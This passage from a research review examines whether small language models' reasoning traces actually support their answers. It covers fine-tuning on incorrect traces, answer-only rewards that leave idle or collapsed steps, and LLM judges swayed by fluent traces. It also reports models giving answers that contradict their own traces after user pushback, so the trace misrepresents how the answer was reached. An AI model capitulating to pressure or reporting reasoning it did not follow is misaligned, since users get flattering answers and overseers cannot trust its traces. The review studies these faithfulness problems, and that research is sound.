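Incorrect traces led to better answers than correct ones in three of the six comparisons and worse answers in the other three. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces, which is the same in both kinds, and ignored their meaning. Another possible reason is that most of the models could learn to answer just as well without traces, so ignoring them did little harm. Only Qwen on MARCO clearly benefited from traces when compared with the column for answers alone.

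The step scores are less reliable than the answer scores. Models trained to cite wrong facts should rarely cite the right ones, and on bAbI they never did. But on CoTemp their fact scores were 57 to 74%, and on MARCO they outscored the models trained on correct facts. Perhaps the scoring gives credit for partial overlap, which would be high on CoTemp because all the facts in a question concern the same person.

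An incorrect trace can also support its answer. On the Hasratyan question, the Qwen model trained on correct traces called the relation "equal" instead of "during", but it cited the museum job, so a reader can still get the answer from the trace.

The study's main result is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. Read literally, this is the share of all test problems, including those with incorrect traces, that had both a correct trace and a correct answer. The figure is therefore low partly because many traces were wrong, and it does not measure how often a correct trace leads to a correct answer.

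Bhambri and colleagues (2026) write on their project page that correct traces led to correct solutions "only 28% of the time", which suggests that a correct trace usually leads to a wrong answer. The results for the separate data sets don't fit this. The study also reports how often a wrong answer followed a correct trace. These rates fit its other scores only if they are percentages of the correct traces. Read that way, they imply that Llama answered correctly after 48% of its correct traces on CoTemp, 5% on MARCO and 94.5% on bAbI. Qwen's figures are 57%, 7% and 95.5%. On MARCO, both models did far worse after a correct trace than they did overall. This probably reflects differences between the questions, since it is hard to see how correct steps could do so much harm.

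Bhambri and colleagues also conclude from a statistical test that the correctness of the trace and of the answer are independent. They ran the test on models trained on incorrect traces, whose steps were designed to have no correct relation to the answers. Failing to detect a relationship does not prove that there is none. The advantage of incorrect traces on CoTemp disappeared in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which answered correctly 82.0% of the time after training on correct traces, 79.3% after training on incorrect ones, and 82.9% after training on answers alone.

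### Readable traces and useful traces

The same study fine-tuned models on text from DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes long reasoning traces. Training on the full R1 traces led to the most correct answers on CoTemp for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's short correct traces did worst, behind summaries of the R1 traces and explanations R1 wrote afterwards.

Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people in the United States to rate the traces. Each person saw one kind of trace, with five questions, and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

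| Kind of trace | Helped the reader understand the model's conclusion | Mental demand | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 trace | 3.31 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Summary of R1 trace | 4.53 | 2.87 | 2.39 |
| R1's later explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Program's correct trace | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.86 |

The traces that taught the models best were therefore the hardest for people to read. But the traces also differ in length and content. For a question about Stine Bosse's employers, R1 goes through nine other employers in its trace and compares their dates with the period in question. The program's trace gives the relation and the two jobs that overlap. It supports the answer but leaves out the search that finds those jobs, so a model has to do the search before it writes the trace. R1's steps may help because they include the search.

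### Whether small models gain from long traces

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that long traces helped large student models and hurt small ones. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long traces with second thoughts and checks, and another, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote short ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

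| Student model | Short traces (%) | Long traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 |

The pattern is consistent, but some of the differences are small. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3.1 points with long traces, and 1.3 of those points come from one test, where its scores of 10.0% and 3.3% appear to differ by two questions. Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either kind alone, and the same model averaged 45.9% with one long trace for every four short ones.

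Li, Yue and colleagues also looked at which tokens became more or less likely after fine-tuning on long traces or on traces from a larger teacher. The tokens that changed most were mostly stylistic words, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This fits the idea that imitation teaches the form of reasoning first. But a student model that had learned to check its work would also write "wait" more often, and the researchers scored only the answers, not the steps that followed the word.

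In the later CoTemp results of Bhambri and colleagues, by contrast, the long R1 traces helped Llama-3.2-1B more than any other model they tested. A small model may be able to carry out the long procedure when comparing dates but only imitate its wording in competition mathematics, which is much harder.

### What a reward for the answer scores

In reinforcement learning, the model writes both the trace *t* and the answer *a*. If the reward *R*(*a*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training objective is to maximize the average reward. The trace does not appear in this reward.

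The trace does appear in the update. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives attempt *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

Training then makes every token of an attempt with a positive score more likely, including the tokens in its steps. Suppose a group consists of the four traces for the knights-and-knaves puzzle. The sound, idle and flawed traces end in the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the contradicted trace gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the three traces with right answers each score 0.58 and the contradicted trace scores −1.73. Training therefore encourages the idle trace as strongly as the sound one. The contradicted trace scores low only because its answer is wrong, and a trace whose mistaken steps led to a wrong answer would have scored the same.

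Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty applies to the steps, but it measures only how much the model has changed.

Rewarding correct answers can indirectly improve a model's steps if it needs good steps to reach those answers, because attempts with good steps then receive more reward on average. If the model can answer correctly without good steps, the reward does not depend on their quality. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded one model only for correct maze plans, and valid traces became rarer.

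### Rising rewards and shrinking steps

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed a more extreme change in questions about what people believe. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Harder versions nest up to four beliefs, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is.

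The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. An attempt earned 1 point for the required format and 2 for the right answer, and lost the same number for missing either. The format rule checked only for markers around the reasoning and the answer, not what the model wrote between them.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the right answers alone. The table gives accuracy on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs. The last row is for a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that accepts much longer inputs.

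| Model | Before training (%) | After rewards (%) | After imitation of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| 7 billion | 52.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| 7 billion, long-input | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter as its accuracy nearly doubled. Both this model and the 0.5-billion-parameter model often just repeated the final answer or echoed the structure of the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model also wrote less, while the 7-billion-parameter models kept their responses long. Lu and colleagues call the change in the small models "reasoning collapse".

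The reward did not favor short responses, but training could remove steps that didn't improve the answer without lowering the reward. A small model may do better without these steps because each one is another chance to make a mistake. The results of imitating answers alone suggest that even the larger models don't need written steps for these questions. However, imitating answers alone reduced accuracy on school mathematics to nearly zero, while training with rewards left it unchanged.

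GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored reasoning on the hardest questions from 0 to 1 for coherence and agreement with the story. The long-input 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The 3-billion-parameter model's score also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60, so it is not a clear case of collapse.

Lu and colleagues then gave traces from these two models to GPT-4o-mini, which answered 30.5% of the hardest questions correctly without traces. With traces from the long-input 7-billion-parameter model, it answered 91.8% correctly, or 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. With traces from the 3-billion-parameter model, it answered 76.2% correctly, or 55.8% without the conclusion.

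Removing the conclusion from a trace gives a rough test of whether its steps support the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's steps helped substantially, but the accuracy they produced was far below the model's own 88.2%. Even the lower figures could overstate the support, because the answer may also appear earlier in a trace. Imitation had preserved the form of the steps even when their content was wrong, but rewarding answers did not reliably preserve that form.

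### Rewards for new deductions

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* adds the steps to the reward. Its method, SPRING, has the model write its own formal version of the clues and then alternate between ordinary sentences and formal statements, which the solver Z3 checks. When the model's version of the clues yields a single answer, the reward is

*R* = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × (0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction).

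The novelty and consistency terms come from the study's two tests that withhold the clues. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, a right answer after only novel, consistent steps gets a reward of 1.55. The idle trace gets 1.15 because its remarks are compatible with the answer but contain no deductions. A wrong answer after novel, consistent steps gets 0.60. Only the novelty term gives the sound trace a higher reward than the idle one.

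The table compares the full reward with a reward for answers and readable formal output. The first two columns show the better result from two prompts. All the models are Qwen3.

| Test and model size | Before training (%) | Reward for answers (%) | Full reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, 1.7 billion | 31.9 | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| ZebraLogic, 4 billion | 24.0 | 67.3 | 73.7 |
| ZebraLogic, 8 billion | 50.4 | 70.9 | 77.9 |
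| AR-LSAT, 1.7 billion | 20.9 | 35.7 | 47.0 |
| AR-LSAT, 4 billion | 7.7 | 66.5 | 72.2 |
| AR-LSAT, 8 billion | 33.5 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| Knights and Knaves, 1.7 billion | 53.3 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Knights and Knaves, 4 billion | 55.3 | 76.6 | 88.7 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 billion | 56.0 | 77.1 | 93.1 |

ZebraLogic consists of zebra puzzles, and AR-LSAT consists of analytical questions from a law school admission test. The full reward beat the reward for answers in every case, by about 6 to 16 points, but the reward for answers by itself produced more than half of the total gain in most cases.

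The evidence about step quality covers only the 4-billion-parameter model on ZebraLogic and compares the full reward with versions that lack some of its parts. The validity figures count only steps that the program could read.

| Reward | Puzzles solved (%) | Solved: number of steps | Solved: valid steps (%) | Failed: number of steps | Failed: valid steps (%) | Failed: contradictions per 100 steps |
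|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.7 | 22.4 | 99 | 9.4 | 99 | 0.46 |
| Without novelty | 61.4 | 35.2 | 98 | 49.1 | 82 | 6.77 |
| Without novelty or contradiction | 66.1 | 34.8 | 95 | 11.2 | 91 | 2.52 |

In solved puzzles, nearly all the readable steps were already valid, so the novelty term mainly removed unnecessary ones. Without that term, the reward required only that steps avoid contradictions and fit the answer. The model trained this way solved fewer puzzles than the model rewarded for answers alone, which solved 67.3%.

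The failed traces under the full reward end in wrong answers even though almost all of their steps are valid. They are less than half as long as the successful traces, so many of them probably stop before they determine the answer, and the model then guesses. In others, the model may mistranslate the clues and then reason correctly from the mistranslation.

The reward does not rule out disconnected steps. In the two-islander puzzle, "if A is a knave, B is a knight" is a valid, novel step that is consistent with the right answer. If novelty measures the share of steps that are novel, a trace with only this step would earn full marks, even though three of the four assignments would still be possible. Testing whether the steps alone imply the answer would detect this problem.

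### Rewards for dependence on the steps

Other methods train the answer to depend on the steps without checking whether the steps are right. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* divides this goal into three requirements: the steps carry the information the answer needs, the model has no shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and the steps causally affect the answer. A trace can meet all three requirements and still contain bad reasoning.

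*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) made an early attempt to strengthen the effect of reasoning steps on the answer, training a small model partly on counterfactual traces (traces with altered content). *FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) generates training examples automatically. Its program replaces one step with an unrelated fact in the same writing style and lets the model continue. If the answer changes, the step counts as causally important. If it doesn't, the program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model rewrites the rest until it reaches its original answer.

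Every step in the resulting trace has passed the test. The program pairs this trace with a version of the original in which an irrelevant fact replaces a randomly chosen step. Training then makes the model prefer the first trace to the second. Both end in the same answer, so the preference does not directly reward accuracy.

The table shows the results with standard errors. SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions.

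| Model and test | Right answers before (%) | Right answers after (%) | Causally important steps before (%) | Causally important steps after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 1.1 | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 1.4 | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 27.4 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 |
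| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 44.0 ± 7.5 | 50.0 ± 7.5 | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 |

Accuracy on GSM8K improved in both models, but only Mistral showed a clear increase in dependence on the steps on that test. All of Qwen's gains in dependence are smaller than their standard errors. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to more faithful reasoning. But Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.6 points and its dependence by only 0.7, so practice at avoiding irrelevant sentences is an equally good explanation for that result.

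It is also hard to tell from the test whether an answer changed because it depended on the step or because it was unstable. The models generated words partly at random, so an uncertain answer may change even if the step made no difference. This may be why Mistral had its highest share of important steps on StrategyQA, where it gave the fewest right answers. A false step also passes the test if it changes the answer, as does a step that only states the answer.

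Two other papers report much larger gains than FRIT, but they use different tests, so the figures are not comparable. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) reports faithfulness gains of up to 70 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning and over training that supervises each step. *CASE* (2026) combines training with masking while the model runs, to strengthen the path from steps to answer and suppress the direct path from the question. It reports an average improvement of more than 37% over the strongest earlier methods, with competitive accuracy. Blocking the direct path does not guarantee genuine deduction, because a model could still pick an answer from the question, write it into the trace and then copy it.

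### Rewards for steps that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, a method that rewards a model for reasoning traces that lead other models to the same answer. REMUL cuts each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each shortened trace to three listener models, which continue the reasoning. The model that wrote the trace gets one point each time a listener reaches its answer, whether or not that answer is correct, for a maximum of nine points.

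The models have 14 billion parameters, so they are above the small range. For Qwen3-14B, the study gives the following averages over four reasoning tests, relative to the original model:

| Training | Right answers (points) | Changed answers that cite the hint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching listeners | −3.2 | +4.1 |
| REMUL, which adds training on right answers | +1.8 | +2.5 |

The second measure adds a hint to the question, as in the standard test, and assesses faithfulness rather than support. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered this measure by 1.8. The changes are modest, and one of the four tests has only 120 questions. Other measurements suggest that REMUL's answers also depended somewhat more on the steps, and its traces became shorter and more direct.

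The listener reward resembles the definition of support, but the listeners are also given the question. If they can solve the knights-and-knaves puzzle on their own, they will all reach the right answer even when given the idle trace. The reward tests the steps only when the listeners would disagree without them. A model could also get the full reward by stating its answer in the first quarter of the trace, with or without a reason for it.

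REMUL's training on right answers pulls in the opposite direction from its listener reward. It applies the imitation penalty to the answer tokens alone:

*L* = −log *p*(*a* | *x*, *t*).

When a trace points to a wrong answer, this penalty trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It can raise accuracy by weakening the connection between trace and answer, which the listener reward is meant to strengthen.

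## Grading the steps of small models on ordinary questions

A program can check a path through a maze by replaying it, but it cannot check an explanation of which of two films came out first or why a patient has a fever. Researchers have a judge grade these explanations step by step, and the judge is far more often another language model than a person. Some studies ask the judge whether each step is correct. Others ask which answer the steps lead to, which is much closer to asking whether the steps support the model's answer. Scores differ greatly depending on which question the judge is asked.

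### Flawed steps behind right answers

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports some of the highest figures for small models. The study tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on word problems from GSM8K, science questions from ARC, and HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered with a plain instruction to reason step by step and with three variations on it. This produced about 298 traces for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and 10,734 in all.

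Three commercial language models scored every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority decided. The average over a trace is its Reasoning Integrity Score. Advani called a trace flawed if it scored below 0.8, and counted the flawed traces among the right answers:

| Questions | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
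| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

By this count, 50 to 69% of the models' right answers came with flawed reasoning. The score adds half marks to Nwadike and colleagues' step validity rate, and it measures whether the steps are valid, not whether they support the answer.

In the study's opening example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. Advani points out that the multiplier should be 0.15. The product is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16, and the two mistakes cancel out. A reader who accepts both steps gets 12, so the trace supports its answer even though the steps are wrong, as in the knights-and-knaves puzzle.

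Suppose the model had correctly written 80 × 0.2 = 16 and then answered 12. The steps would be disconnected, because the answer would no longer follow from them. But this trace could well score higher than the original, because it contains one false statement instead of two. The idle trace would again get full marks.

Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. With the plain instruction, 60.3% were calculation errors (including wrong numbers and misapplied facts), 25.2% were invented information, and 14.3% were logical leaps. A calculation error or an invented fact usually leaves the answer connected to the steps, while a leap may not. On average, 58.2% of right answers had flawed traces. As a rough estimate, if 14.3% of those traces were disconnected from their answers, that would be about 8% of right answers.

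This estimate could be too high or too low. The 14.3% is a share of steps, not of traces, and a leap in the middle of a trace need not affect the end. On the other hand, the score misses disconnected traces whose steps are all true. Still, most of the 50 to 69% seems to be bad steps that lead to the answer rather than steps unconnected to it.

### Retrieval and self-critique

The three variations on the plain instruction were meant to improve the steps. The first added relevant information to the prompt, as if a search system had retrieved it. In the second, the model had to review its reasoning after solving the problem, and in the third, it had to verify each step before going on.

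Advani measures the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Retrieval raised the step score by 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, and made almost no difference on ARC. Self-critique and verification lowered it in 78% of the comparisons, by 0.14 and 0.15 on average.

The benefit of retrieval is less informative than it looks, because a model can write better steps by copying the "retrieved" text. According to the supplementary material, that text was a breakdown of the correct solution for GSM8K and ARC, and the sentences containing the answer for HotpotQA. Advani acknowledges that perfect retrieval sets an upper limit, but a search system would not normally find a breakdown of the solution.

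Advani attributes the harm from self-critique to "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model writes text that resembles a review and introduces new errors. That is plausible, but the effect is small. A *d* of −0.14 puts the average trace with self-critique at about the 44th percentile of traces without it, if the scores follow a bell curve. The types of error don't explain the harm either. Under all three variations, calculation errors made up a smaller share of flawed steps, and invented facts and leaps made up a larger share, but only one variation helped.

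Advani trained a small classifier to recognize flawed traces without a judge, using a numerical summary of the text and features such as the number of steps. It reproduced the judges' labels well (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and ran about 100 times faster. However, it can't be more accurate than those labels, and it does not detect whether the answer follows from the steps.

### Measures that count shared words

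Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 999 questions from MenatQA, a set of questions that depend on dates. Their abstract reports accuracy above 70% but poor scores for reasoning. They conclude that the model relies on pattern matching rather than computation.

The accuracy figure conflicts with the study's robustness table, where the exact-match score on the unaltered questions is 0.011, or about 11 right answers out of 999. Exact match gives 0 to a right answer inside a longer sentence, so the true accuracy may be considerably higher. But neither of the study's tables contains an accuracy near 70%. The closest figure is a robustness score of 0.73 to 0.74, and its formula gives 0.6 to any model whose results stay the same when the questions are reworded, even if every answer is wrong.

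The reasoning scores mostly measure shared words:

- **Backward consistency (15%).** The model reasons from question to answer, then from answer back to question. The score is the share of distinct words that the two texts have in common. Two sound arguments in different words would score low.
- **Transitivity (32.2%).** This compares every pair of steps and counts those where the second begins with the thing the first ended with. In a perfect chain of six steps, only 5 of the 15 pairs do. With the extra credit that the study gives for shared names, that chain would score about 42%.
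- **Faithfulness (4.32 out of 5).** Every explanation starts with one point. It earns more for repeating words from the question, mentioning the answer, overlapping from step to step, and using words such as "because". An explanation can get 4 points without containing an argument.

A score of 15% therefore does not mean that 15% of the traces were consistent, and even flawless reasoning would not score much higher than 32.2%.

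One result from Sahoo and colleagues bears on whether the steps support the answer. When they changed a number in the question, the final answer changed in 99.9% of cases, but they report that the new number appeared in the steps in only 67.7%. In the rest, something other than the visible steps may have changed the answer. The answer may also have been unstable, because the study counts any change, whether the new answer is right or wrong. The study's other results show only that a 0.6-billion-parameter model rarely gave the expected answer in the expected form.

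### Asking which answer the steps imply

Ovalle and colleagues tested support more directly by having a judge infer the answer from the steps alone. They tested six models, none of them small. The steps in English failed to support 0.6 to 2.0% of right answers and 3.4 to 12.9% of wrong ones, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B had fewer mismatches between steps and answer overall with its thinking mode on (0.9%) than off (2.2%).

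One of the paper's examples shows how the judge can create a mismatch. In the trace, the model considers four statements about population growth, rejects three and chooses D. The judge marks both A and D as supported, then names A as the conclusion.

For small models, the best figures come from Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARity*, who used multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the options that the reasoning endorsed with the final answer. The study reports how many responses were consistent and how many were both consistent and right, from which one can work out the mismatches among right and wrong answers separately:

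| Model | All responses: mismatch (%) | Right answers: mismatch (%) | Wrong answers: mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 9 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for right answers | 25 | 16 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full CLARity training | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 1 |

About a tenth of the two small models' right answers had mismatches, far below Advani's figures and close to the rough estimate of 8%. The difference between the two models comes entirely from their wrong answers. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a program to check steps, likewise reports that smaller models more often reason validly and then give the wrong answer.

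Rewarding right answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.4% to 61.1% but more than doubled the mismatches between its reasoning and its answers. CLARity adds a penalty when a small judge finds a mismatch, along with other changes to the training. Together, these removed most of the increase in mismatches at about the same accuracy.

Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch. The reasoning may rule out every option before the model picks one, support several options when the model gives only some of them, or support one option when the model gives another. Only the last is a plain contradiction. The second is milder because the steps support the chosen option but give no reason to leave out the others.

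Most wrong answers in the table still follow from their steps. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a typical example, a medical question that a smaller and a larger Qwen model answered with equally fluent explanations of the same length. The explanations differ on one fact of anatomy, and the model that got that fact wrong carried the error through to its conclusion. By contrast, most wrong answers in Dai and Fan's counting task did not follow from the visible steps.

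### Kinds of mismatch

*CORA* (2026), a study of models that also read images, counts an answer as inconsistent if the reasoning implies a different answer or gives no real evidence for it. The contradicted trace fits the first description and the idle trace the second. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, divides the subject more finely, for transcripts of safety tests in which there is often no right answer:

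| Class | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text does not engage with the question |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer |
| Contradictory reasoning | The steps argue in incompatible directions |
| Apparent confusion | The steps do not build towards any conclusion |
| Reasoning reversal | The steps conclude one thing and the answer says another |
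| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores considerations that the steps raised |

Santano applied these classes to three large models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Between 0 and 26% of transcripts were inconsistent, depending on the model and the test, and most of the inconsistent ones fell into the first two classes.

Many of these cases reflect what the provider reveals more than how the model reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the 26% figure, shows only a summary of its reasoning, so a trace may look thin because the summary leaves things out. One DeepSeek transcript counted as "absent reasoning" because it contained no trace. In another case, gpt-oss-120b planned "a brief refusal" and then refused briefly, but the judge classed this as abandonment because the steps also mentioned giving some general guidance.

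The results also depend on which model is the judge. Santano built a set of 60 transcripts with known labels, making most of the inconsistent ones by editing real transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 found 71% of the inconsistencies, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 39%. Even Opus did not label any of the examples of contradictory reasoning as contradictory.

### When the steps hold and the answer changes

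Clear contradictions become much more common when a user pushes back. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "Most people disagree with this." In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C, which placed tonsillar tissue between two folds of the throat. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again, concluded "The answer is C", and answered D.

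For each question that a model first got right, Li and colleagues looked at the moment its answer first became wrong and asked whether the trace still reached the right conclusion. They ran five sizes of Qwen3 with the thinking mode on and off:

| Qwen3 size | Trace still right, thinking on (%) | Trace still right, thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 51 | 37 |
| 4 billion | 69 | 36 |
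| 8 billion | 66 | 40 |
| 14 billion | 82 | 15 |
| 32 billion | 69 | 23 |

Each figure comes from only 41 to 121 changed answers, so the differences between neighboring sizes mean little. The small models don't look worse than the large ones here, but the percentages describe only answers that changed, and the study does not report how often the smaller models changed theirs.

In a separate run on general-knowledge questions with thinking on, 12.0% of Qwen3-32B's initially right answers became wrong at some point. The trace was still right in 50.7% of those cases, or about 6% of the initially right answers. With thinking off, 30.1% became wrong, and the text was still right in 12.8% of those cases, or about 4% of the initially right answers.

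Thinking slightly increased the cases where only the answer went wrong, from 4% to 6%. It mainly reduced the other changed answers, from 26% to 6%, and in most of those the reasoning went wrong too. Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning trace creates the gap between steps and answer, but this seems too strong a description of these results.

The labels look fairly reliable. The judge saw neither the question nor the right answer. When GPT-4o judged 100 of the contradictory cases again, it identified the same conclusion in 86, no conclusion in 13 and a different one in the remaining case. But both judges received at most 6,000 characters of each trace, so if the end of a long trace was cut off, they would have missed any change of conclusion there.

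A further test suggests that the model usually reached the right conclusion. Li and colleagues took 80 contradictory cases and checked which letter was most probable if the model answered immediately after the trace. The right letter was most probable in 84% of them. In those cases, the wrong answer must have emerged while the model was writing its reply to the user.

### How reliable the judges are

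Fluent steps can make a judge accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judges then decided whether each answer was correct, with and without seeing the reasoning trace. The table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong and the right answers.

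| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without trace (%) | Wrong answers accepted: with trace (%) | Right answers rejected: without trace (%) | Right answers rejected: with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The weaker judges became more lenient after reading the steps, while the strongest became so strict that it rejected nearly half of the right answers. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into traces to make them less fluent. This made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, although it had not changed.

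*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert graders of mathematics, describes cases in which the judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave too high a mark. The judge tended to grade generously when the solution looked plausible or reached the correct result.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step in each with a version that did not follow from the earlier ones:

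| Judge | Bad steps caught (%) | Correct steps flagged (%) | Fully correct solutions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 54.9 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 49.3 |

The judges still rated the completeness of the reasoning at about 3 out of 4 after 70% of the middle steps were deleted. This weakness matters most when a judge has to assess whether the steps support the answer.

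False alarms could account for much of Advani's headline figure. The study's main text names GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judges, but the supplementary material names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Suppose a single judge flags 29.6% of correct steps, independently of each other. One flagged step lowers the score of a flawless four-step trace to 0.75, so 75% of such traces would fall below 0.8. At o4-mini's rate of 10.4%, the share would be 36%. A majority vote should raise fewer false alarms than one judge, and the mathematics in *C2-Faith* is harder than Advani's questions, so these figures only illustrate how large the problem could be.

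Advani reports substantial agreement between the judges, with a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps. Kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If *c* were 50%, the judges would have agreed about 83% of the time. Judges that share a bias will agree on the same mistakes, though, so this agreement doesn't show that their grades were accurate.

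Some grading errors come from the program that reads the judge's verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100% on trivia questions because this program searched for the word "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT".

Even with a perfect judge, the share of traces counted as flawed depends on the cut-off. *Right Is Not Enough (2025)* has its judge reject a solution for any single error, while Advani's cut-off of 0.8 allows two completely wrong steps in ten. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of being completely wrong. Under either rule, 34% of four-step traces would count as flawed. For ten-step traces, the share would be 65% if one error is enough and 7% with the 0.8 cut-off. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the rates only for 0.8.

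## Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

Even a reliable judge cannot tell from a reasoning trace whether the model needed the steps to reach its answer. Researchers test this by cutting the trace short, inserting an error, deleting a step, or giving the trace to another model. A trace can score low on these tests for several reasons besides bad reasoning.

### Cutting the trace short and inserting errors

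*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The questions were multiple choice, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

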